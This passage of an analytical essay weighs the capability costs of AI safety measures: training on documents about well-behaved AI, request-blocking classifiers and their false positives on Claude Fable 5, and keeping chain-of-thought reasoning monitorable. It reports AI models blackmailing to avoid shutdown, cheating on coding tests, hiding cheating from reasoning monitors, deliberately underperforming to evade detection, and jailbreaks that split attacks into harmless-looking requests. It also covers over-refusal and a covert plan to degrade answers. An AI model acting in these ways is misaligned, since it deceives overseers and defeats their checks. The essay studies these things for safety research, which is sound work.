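Two ordinary models of about the same size did well on the safety questions without being trained on any invented documents. Given the same instruction to be harmless, OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 8%, compared with 34% for the baseline and 9% for the models trained on the documents. Tice and colleagues copied most of OLMo 3's post-training but left out its reinforcement learning. A frontier developer's usual training may already achieve much of what the documents did here, so adding them might help little.

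The documents also resembled the test. The textbook questions covered new situations, but the same model wrote them in the same two-option format about the same kinds of risk. Training instead on stories about kind and loyal AI characters, which had nothing to do with the test questions, worked much less well. The researchers think this may be because the stories contained too much plot and scenery.

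OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third trained on neither. All three then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks to teach them to reason.

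On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On five of seven tests that used open-ended chat, the copy trained on accounts of good behaviour and the copy trained on accounts of bad behaviour did about equally well. Both did at least as well as the copy with no documents, so perhaps any discussion of AI safety helps a little, whatever the AI in it does. When the models had to act, for instance by writing code for a task that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. Their scores on a science test and a programming test did not differ significantly either. In the published experiment closest to a frontier model, the documents neither clearly improved behaviour in realistic tasks nor clearly reduced capability.

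OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and it used fewer documents than Tice and colleagues did. Either choice could have hidden a benefit.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better results with different documents: text about the company's constitution (its written description of how Claude should think and behave) and fictional stories about admirable AI. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement also persisted after reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

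Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so at least one safety-focused developer has decided they are worth using. The models improved, but the company changed several other parts of its safety training at the same time, and *Teaching Claude Why* gives no figure for lost capability. Outsiders can't tell how much the documents contributed to the improvement or whether, or by how much, they reduced capability.

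### How easily later training can undo the effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which the method fails, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. It can either follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules that ignore price, or pick the cheapest crew. The team trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. On test cases where the answers differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

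The team then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described the charter correctly and claimed to prefer it about as often as before. A developer that only asked the model questions would have thought the training had worked. This is a serious problem for the two-option tests, which also measure what a model says it would do.

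Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. After training on ordinary worked examples, a 26-billion-parameter model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than one that hadn't. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points.

A rule about fictional ships is easier to override than an aversion to blackmail ought to be, and the researchers mostly ran each version once. They acknowledge that frontier developers may have better methods than the public ones they copied. But frontier post-training includes a huge number of tasks, and it would be surprising if none rewarded a little bad behaviour by mistake. Baines and colleagues conclude that the method works well alongside post-training that already teaches the right behaviour, but can't be relied on to make up for mistakes in that training. They cite a July 2026 study by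 Cho and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, that found improvements in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure.

Before any of these experiments, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that the effect appears only when the text is very prominent in the training data and little later training works against it. The group writes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has an interest in believing that such text does no harm. Still, its view fits part of the evidence. Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training but by only 6 afterwards.

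Another objection is that the worst risk doesn't come from imitation, because a capable system could achieve more of almost any goal with more power, whatever it has read about AI. If so, the documents might remove the early, visible signs of misalignment and leave the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model directly on scenarios like those in their tests. The model passed the tests, but its behaviour on other measures did not improve. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect.

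### Why not remove the text about AI risk?

Stories about dangerous AI may make models trained on them dangerous. Tice and colleagues recommend adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data rather than filtering these stories out, partly because adding examples worked better. Doing both lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 4% before post-training, but after post-training it was only about 2 points better than adding examples alone. The filter was also crude, removing about 9% of the web text, including anything that mentioned large language models or OpenAI.

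The other reason is that people need models that understand AI risk. One of the researchers expected that a model without this text would reason much worse about AI, which would make it less useful for safety research and for advising governments or the public. The filtered model averaged only about 1 point below the baseline on the seven benchmarks, but none of them is designed to measure how well a model understands AI risk. A developer who filters out weapons knowledge can at least argue that few users need it, but the people who lose most from filtering this text include those trying to make AI safe.

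Not knowing about bad behavior might even make a model less safe. Suppose a model discovers during reinforcement learning that it can get a reward by tampering with a test. If it has read about this problem, it may have learned that developers regard the trick as cheating. Otherwise, it has less information to guide it when it could cheat in the same way elsewhere. Many of the invented documents therefore describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

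Tice and colleagues make an exception for some technical material. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching, and leaving them out of the training data would affect few ordinary users.

### What the break-even method gives

The late version had nearly the same safety result as the version with documents throughout and lost less capability, so it is the better one to assess. Its average score fell by 1.9 points from 49.3, or 3.8%. If the model's value falls in proportion, then $c = 0.038$. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 34% to 9%, a drop of about 72%, so $r = 0.72$ if the risk of disaster falls by the same share. The study didn't measure the risk itself, so this calculation uses $p = 0.01$ from the first invented example.

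The remaining input is $q$, the chance that a frontier model would get the same benefit. Everything depends on this guess. Rearranging the break-even formula shows how large it must be:

$$q > \frac{c}{p\,r\,(D/V)} = \frac{0.038}{0.01 \times 0.72 \times (D/V)} \approx \frac{5.3}{D/V}.$$

The table gives the required chance for three sizes of disaster. The top row uses the loss measured when documents were added throughout training. The bottom row uses a loss of 1%, in case much of the measured loss is noise.

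| Share of the model's value lost | Disaster 20 times as bad as losing the model | 200 times | 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 65% | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 3.8% | 26% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

If a disaster would be 200 times as bad as losing the model, the late version is worth adopting as long as the chance that the full benefit carries over is more than about 2.6%. A partial benefit would also be enough if the documents remove at least 1.9% of the risk on average.

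That seems a low threshold, but the 72% is probably too high. If a frontier model starts closer to OLMo 3's 13%, a drop to 9% removes only about 30% of the misaligned choices, and the required chance rises to 6.3%. OpenAI's results suggest that these particular documents are unlikely to bring a large benefit, but also that they reduce capability only slightly. Anthropic's results are a reason to expect more from better documents. A developer that takes the larger disasters seriously should probably include some such documents, unless its own tests show a substantial loss of capability. It shouldn't relax any other safeguard because of them.

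Only a frontier developer can run the experiment that would narrow $q$ most. The developer would make three copies of a pretrained frontier model, then train the first on the documents, the second on the same amount of invented text about something else, and the third on neither. Each copy would then go through the company's entire normal post-training, including safety training and reinforcement learning. Without the second copy, the developer couldn't tell whether a change came from the documents' content or from the extra training.

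The safety tests should give the models real tools and long tasks, and should be written by people who have not seen the documents. The developer should also check whether the first copy more often recognises that it is being tested, since OpenAI warns that this could make a model look better behaved than it is. Half a billion tokens of documents would add little to the cost, but running the post-training three times would be expensive. The developer could start with a smaller model from the same family and repeat the experiment on the largest one only if the first copy behaved better than the second.

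## Filters that block dangerous requests and some harmless ones

A filter works outside the model, unlike safety training and changes to the training data, which alter the model itself. It is usually a smaller AI system, called a classifier, that reads each request and answer and estimates how likely they are to be dangerous. If the estimate is above a threshold, the filter blocks the exchange. The model keeps all its skills, so its benchmark scores needn't change. The loss in capability comes from the harmless requests the filter blocks and the computing power it uses.

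*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the filters it came to prefer over removing weapons knowledge from training data. The team started with written rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote thousands of example requests and answers of both kinds, and the team produced more by translating and rephrasing them.

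The team trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the request before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, updating its estimate after each token of whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

As with data filters, a lower threshold is stricter and blocks more requests, both dangerous and harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The table shows three possible settings, with invented error rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% on harmless requests.

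| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Extra harmless blocks per extra dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| Medium | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 600 |
| Strict | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 22,500 |

An error rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but at the medium setting about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Write $b$ for the share of all requests that are dangerous, $s$ for the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ for the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

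$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Here only 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous ($b$), so even a tiny rate of wrongly blocking harmless requests ($f$) produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. For half of the blocks to be correct at the medium setting, the filter could wrongly block only one harmless request in about 105,000.

A filter can be worth having even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. The choice of setting depends on the last column of the table. Suppose a wrong block wastes £1 worth of the user's time, and one dangerous request in a million leads to a disaster that does £1 trillion of damage. Stopping a dangerous request is then worth £1 million on average, which easily justifies the strict setting. If only one in a billion does, stopping a request is worth £1,000, which justifies the medium setting but not the strict one. The developer has to guess the chance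 of disaster, although it can count the wrong blocks.

A blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again, which this calculation ignores. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. However, making a weapon takes many correct answers. If an attacker needs ten and has a 60% chance of getting each one, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, but they call it illustrative because it treats the steps as independent. An attacker who finds one trick that works on most questions can reuse it, so developers worry most about these "universal" jailbreaks.

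### What the first version cost

The first prototype was very hard to break. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found one that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, and hardly anyone would use a chatbot that refused so often.

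Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers, built from a smaller model, on more varied examples. With rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the refusal rate fell to 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model's safety training alone stopped 14%.

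The 0.38 points amount to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.55. It is also an average over all users, and the team found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

The team set the thresholds by first limiting false positives. On longer conversations from a public collection, for example, the filter could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. Within such limits, the team chose the settings that stopped the most jailbreaks. This approach applies the safety-budget standard to a single measure, and it didn't require the team to estimate the probability of a chemical attack.

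The classifiers helped a lot even with other safeguards in place. On a sample of the testers' prompts, safety training lowered the share of successful attacks only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the prototype's request classifier cut it to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The improved version did even better, but the testers had not designed their attacks against it.

### How engineering made the filter cheaper

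A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. A "serious failure" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to old design | Real requests refused | Serious failures | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
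| Small classifier first, larger one second | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The old design judged the request and the answer separately, which let attackers disguise them so that each looked harmless alone. A classifier that reads both together is harder to fool but used 50% more computing power.

To reduce the computing power needed, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks all traffic and passes on only about a tenth. The small classifier can't block anything, so its false alarms use a little extra computing power but don't affect users. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed much of the saving.

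The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. It passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic's headline figures can make the new design's improvement over the old one look larger than it is. The 40-fold saving in computing power is relative to the more compute-intensive second design, and the saving relative to the old one is about 29-fold. If the old design increased computing use by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one would increase it by about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but in their own comparison the old design's rate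 was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

The security figures rest on very few failures. The old design's failure rate would produce between three and four serious failures in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new design is probably more secure, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that. The table does show convincingly that the filter's drawbacks shrank greatly without making it noticeably easier to break. A developer that had judged filters by the 44% prototype would have rejected a method whose drawbacks later almost disappeared.

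A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but that average doesn't show which users are affected. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### Strict filters on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new Mythos class of models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 9 June it released a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with much broader filters than before. Its launch announcement said that it had deliberately made the filters cautious "to release the model both safely and quickly". Anthropic accepted that they would block more harmless requests in return for an earlier launch.

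The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a filter detected such a request in the Claude app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, because a session counts if even one of its requests is flagged. If each session had 20 requests, for example, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, which is still about five times the earlier rate.

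For the time being, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. It later said it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". This reasoning is close to the gross disproportion standard, because Anthropic treated uncertainty about the harm as a reason to use the filter.

Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filter sent the question "What is protein?" to Opus. Futurism quotes a complaint that the filters were catching research on running AI models efficiently on graphics processors. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, publicly praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

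### The plan to weaken answers without saying so

The strongest reaction was to a safeguard that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety tests. If a request appeared to concern developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

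Anthropic added the restriction because it worried that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic admits it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It adds that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical restriction would work against the people most willing to break those terms.

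Researchers who often disagree with each other objected to the plan. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

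Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day and apologised, telling Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It kept the restriction, but requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes a similar statement from a Wired report by Maxwell Zeff. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

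The visible filters didn't steadily become more lenient afterwards. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and had restored it worldwide by early July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The model returned with a new classifier that, Anthropic acknowledged, flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, including far fewer blocks on defensive programming. The filters still blocked requests more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. In the Claude app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, down from 0.59% for Fable 5. Anthropic ran that test without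 the separate filters, so these figures cover only the model's own refusals.

### Was the cost too high, or was it hidden?

That the filters blocked too much is a separate complaint from Anthropic concealing what it was doing. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and said the hidden restriction was the damaging part.

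Whether the visible loss of quality was too great depends on the alternative. Compared with Fable 5 without filters, about 5% of sessions lost some quality. But Anthropic had been unwilling to release an unfiltered Mythos model to the public. If it would otherwise have left everyone on Opus 4.8, most sessions gained a better model and the rest kept roughly what they already had. Anthropic could also have waited until the filters were more accurate. Releasing earlier gave people the model sooner but with more false positives, and a biologist who got little from the early release could fairly say that she had to put up with them for other people's convenience.

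By the same measure, the hidden restriction did little harm, since it affected perhaps three requests in 10,000. That is too few to explain the outcry. Keeping the restriction secret did further harm that this figure doesn't include.

One drawback was that users would have reason to doubt every other answer. Suppose Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5% of difficult questions even without the safeguard. For an average user, with 0.03% of requests affected, the safeguard would cause only about 0.6% of poor answers. But for an AI researcher whose work triggers it on 5% of questions, it would cause about half. The researcher could not tell which half, and might spend days looking for a mistake in his own work. Researchers who evaluate models would have the same difficulty, because they might unknowingly be testing a weakened version.

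A hidden filter would also have made it harder for Anthropic to discover its own errors. Because the filter was visible, the writer could see at once that it had made a mistake on the protein question, and could report it. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. If the filter had been hidden, nobody would have reported a slightly worse answer about proteins. A hidden filter can therefore appear to have few false positives because nobody complains.

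One reasonable argument for secrecy, though, is that each visible block helps an attacker find the boundary and rephrase the request until it passes. A developer that hides the boundary may be able to use a narrower filter that affects fewer innocent users. When Anthropic announced the reversal, it warned that people might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A developer can keep its detection rules secret without hiding that it has restricted an answer. For example, a bank that stops a suspicious payment tells the customer that the payment has not gone through, but doesn't explain which pattern triggered the block. Disclosing a restriction still gives attackers some information. For the restriction on AI development, that seems tolerable, because Anthropic was unsure how much risk the restriction removed.

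Howard's objection differs from both complaints. Developers usually have an incentive to refuse safety measures, but here Anthropic had an incentive to adopt one, because it would benefit commercially and reduce a risk it cared about while rival developers would bear much of the burden. A company in that position will tend to find the safety argument too convincing. As a safeguard, someone with no stake in the company's lead over its rivals could check whether the restriction reduces risk.

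### Can users consent to a cost they can't see?

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though it intended to hide each use of it. One could argue that people who chose Fable 5 after the system card appeared had accepted the terms.

Consent of this kind is possible in principle. Patients in a blinded medical trial agree to take part without knowing whether they're getting a placebo. But researchers explain this beforehand, tell them the odds, and let them refuse. The patients can usually find out afterwards which treatment they had.

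Fable 5 met few of these conditions. The explanation was on page 13 of a document that most customers never open. The 0.03% figure was an average over all traffic, so an AI researcher could learn almost nothing from it about his own chances of being affected. Users could refuse only by choosing another model, and those whose answers Anthropic had weakened would never find out.

A developer can openly refuse to help people who break the terms of service instead of giving them worse answers. Such people may have no right to good answers, but that reasoning doesn't apply to people the filter flags by mistake, such as a medical researcher who trains AI models to study cancer. They have broken no rule and still get worse work than they are paying for.

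The public has not consented to the risk from a looser filter, so a developer can reasonably impose a visible restriction that some customers dislike, just as a pharmacist can refuse to sell a drug without a prescription. A customer who is refused can go elsewhere or challenge the decision. If the pharmacist secretly diluted the drug, the customer would not know to do either, and other customers would have reason to doubt their own medicine.

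### Concentrating the cost on dangerous tasks

A small share of tasks probably accounts for most of the grave risk. If the developer can identify them, it can use very expensive safeguards there and leave everything else alone. Suppose a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive, perhaps because several models check every step. Applied to all tasks, it would make the service unaffordable. Applied to one task in a thousand, it adds

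$$0.001 \times (100 - 1) = 0.099,$$

or about 10%, to the total computing cost. The two-stage classifiers work on this principle, since the expensive stage reads only a small part of the traffic.

Rerouting flagged requests to an older model also limits the loss of skill to a small share of sessions. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. If 5% of work went to Opus 4.8 and lost that much, the average loss would be 0.5 to 1 point. The true average was probably lower, because a rerouted session may contain only one flagged request. The estimated average is about the size of the one-point loss from safety training that troubled the team in the opening example, but here 95% of sessions lose nothing.

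But the biologist loses the full 10 or 20 points on most of her work. Access for vetted users is meant to solve this. From the start, selected cyber defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. By September, Anthropic had a verification programme for life scientists and was about to add its newest model to its programme for security professionals. Vetting, like the proposed separate model for biologists, helps only people who can prove who they are. It also creates accounts worth stealing and doesn't prevent misuse by someone inside an approved organisation.

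Sending a request to a slightly weaker model is much milder than refusing it. In the earlier example, moving from the medium to the strict setting was worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous request was worth at least £22,500. If a wrong reroute costs the user 10p instead of £1, that figure drops to £2,250. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore justify a broader filter. But the fallback has to be safe too, because an attacker sent to Opus 4.8 still gets whatever help Opus gives. The filter removes only the extra danger that Fable 5 would add.

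### How well can a filter find the dangerous tasks?

The 10% figure for expensive safeguards assumed that the developer could pick out exactly the right tasks. Suppose its classifier finds 80% of the dangerous tasks and also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The safeguard then applies to about 1.08% of all tasks and adds about 107% to computing costs, nearly all of it from checking harmless tasks. If the dangerous tasks carry 90% of the total risk, the safeguard also misses 28% of the total risk. With a wrong-flag rate of 0.1%, the added cost would be 18%. Limiting a very expensive safeguard to flagged tasks is therefore practical only if the classifier makes few mistakes, while rerouting flagged tasks to a nearly as capable model can tolerate many more.

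Some tasks are hard to classify because the same work helps both attackers and defenders. A programmer looking for weaknesses in software may want to repair or exploit them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used the type of code as a rough proxy, allowing searches for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, and blocking them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. The company concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. Still, this is better than blocking both, because many defenders can get what they need without anyone having to judge their intentions.

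Other tasks look dangerous only as a whole. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters. In ten sessions, its testers divided an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model both the target and the aim. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results alone, in which case the filters' failure added little danger. As models improve, the harmless-looking pieces may become more useful to attackers.

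A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect a plan spread over twenty. Anthropic therefore requires all traffic to Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Even so, every business customer gives up some privacy, including those who never ask about anything dangerous, so everyone bears some of the burden that rerouting was supposed to concentrate on fewer users.

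Filters based on subject matter are also a poor defence against a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, because it might do so while managing a company's accounts or updating its software, after a request that looks harmless. The developer can instead classify tasks by what the model has permission to do. Most companies let only some employees make payments from the main bank account. They could likewise reserve their most heavily checked AI system for payments, changes to security settings and the training of new models, and give ordinary systems no access to them. Permissions are easier to list than intentions, so this approach should produce fewer mistakes. It wouldn't stop someone from getting help with a pathogen, because an answer can be dangerous even when the model has no access to anything.

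## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers have another AI system read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, to catch the model if it misbehaves on its own initiative. Models already write readable reasoning, so a developer has to decide whether to give up some of that readability to gain capability or save computing power, rather than whether to add a safety measure that reduces capability.

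### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, probably about 100 in a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Some problems need more steps than one pass allows, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues. The text it writes this way is its chain of thought. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to a person jotting down the working of a hard sum.

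Companies adopted the technique because it made models more capable, and the safety benefit was accidental. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain why the text is often revealing in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Pretraining teaches a model to continue human writing, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever reasoning leads to a reward. A model is more likely to skip the tests in a programming task if it has just written that the task is hard and that it could skip them. Training that rewards the cheating therefore tends to reward writing about it first.

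The OpenAI researchers tested this while the company was training what was then its most advanced model. They had an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, look for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of two common kinds of cheating when it could see only the newer model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The researchers could count these cases because both kinds were easy to recognise afterwards, and the monitor may do worse on subtler cheating.

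### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Writing is a bottleneck for a model because each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next, but the model has to reduce them to a single token before it can start another pass. With recurrent depth, the model sends the numbers through the same layers again before it writes the token. A model with 32 layers that loops twice does as much calculation per token as one with 64 layers, but stores the parameters of only 32.

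Suppose a model with 50 layers needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, so it runs 50,000 layer calculations. If looping twice lets it solve the problem in 400 tokens, it runs 40,000. The company saves 20% of the computing power, and the monitor has 60% less text to read. (These numbers are invented.)

Nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers reliably. Researchers call them "neuralese", a word that a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint traces to a 2017 study of two AI agents that communicated in numbers. In the extreme case, a model would feed its last layer's output back to its first layer and wouldn't need to write down any reasoning. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the Astral Codex Ten essayist helped write, discusses this technique as a step towards AI systems that escape human monitoring.

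Looping doesn't hide anything by itself, though. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that a looped model still writes its reasoning. It may need to write less, but so may a larger model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues similarly that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. A developer that rejects looping because it shortens the written reasoning would have to reject larger models for the same reason. It makes more sense to limit the loss of monitorability than to ban one design. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions.

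### The monitorability tax

The term "monitorability tax" comes from a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. They tried to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated less, but still often, and the monitor now missed nearly all of it. Early in training, however, the penalty had made the model more capable without making it cheat more. A developer that doesn't apply such a penalty therefore gives up this improvement. Baker and colleagues thought this might be necessary because it is hard to tell when a model starts hiding its cheating.

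They also expected pressure to cut costs. Shorter reasoning, or a design that does more computing per token, makes a model cheaper and faster but leaves the monitor less to read. They had not yet seen this cause a problem. If it did, developers might have to release slightly weaker models or pay for more computing power to keep the reasoning readable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) measured one form of this trade-off. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, applied reinforcement learning to all of them on the same tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They scored monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that a monitor identifies by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that identifies 90% of the relevant cases and clears 80% of the others scores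 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. With that extra power, the large model could also have reasoned for longer and done slightly better. The tax is therefore either more computing power for the same capability or slightly less capability for the same computing power. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger.

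Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000 to do equally well. Computing power is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the smaller model uses 60% more, which is a 60% tax by Leike's definition. The customer may also wait longer for an answer, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

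The same researchers found a way to learn more that needs less computing. After the model had answered, they asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had relied on a hint. Its reasoning about this question often revealed something its first reasoning had left out. A developer can save such questions for suspicious cases, so most tasks need no extra computing. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

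### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. The table shows some results from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unwanted actions flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
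| Tasks with a less serious flag | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning of about 1,000 tokens that followed an instruction about its own wording | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The instructions in the last row were harmless, such as to use only lowercase letters. OpenAI tracks how well a model can control the wording of its reasoning, which it calls controllability, because a model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating details out of its reasoning.

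A monitor that could read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, largely because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned longer, though it remained on two of the tests. A monitor that could see both reasoning and actions also generally did worse on Astra. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

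Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, including by deliberately doing badly in tests. It didn't seem able to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the main danger lies in tasks it can complete without writing any reasoning. The range of such tasks has grown, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have increased about tenfold.

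OpenAI responded by monitoring all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which takes a lot of computing power. It also has no current plans to offer a version that doesn't reason in writing. Running Astra at higher reasoning effort for sensitive work would be a simple further step. This would probably recover much of the lost monitorability, but customers would pay more and wait longer.

### Did the design cause the decrease?

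The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth first appeared in The Information, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm because the company had limited the use of looping. The Information had also reported that the limit was meant to keep the reasoning readable, according to the essay on Astra's architecture. According to the essay, it is reasonable to worry that OpenAI trained Astra to use many loops. If the limit is only a setting, the company might be able to raise it without training a new model.

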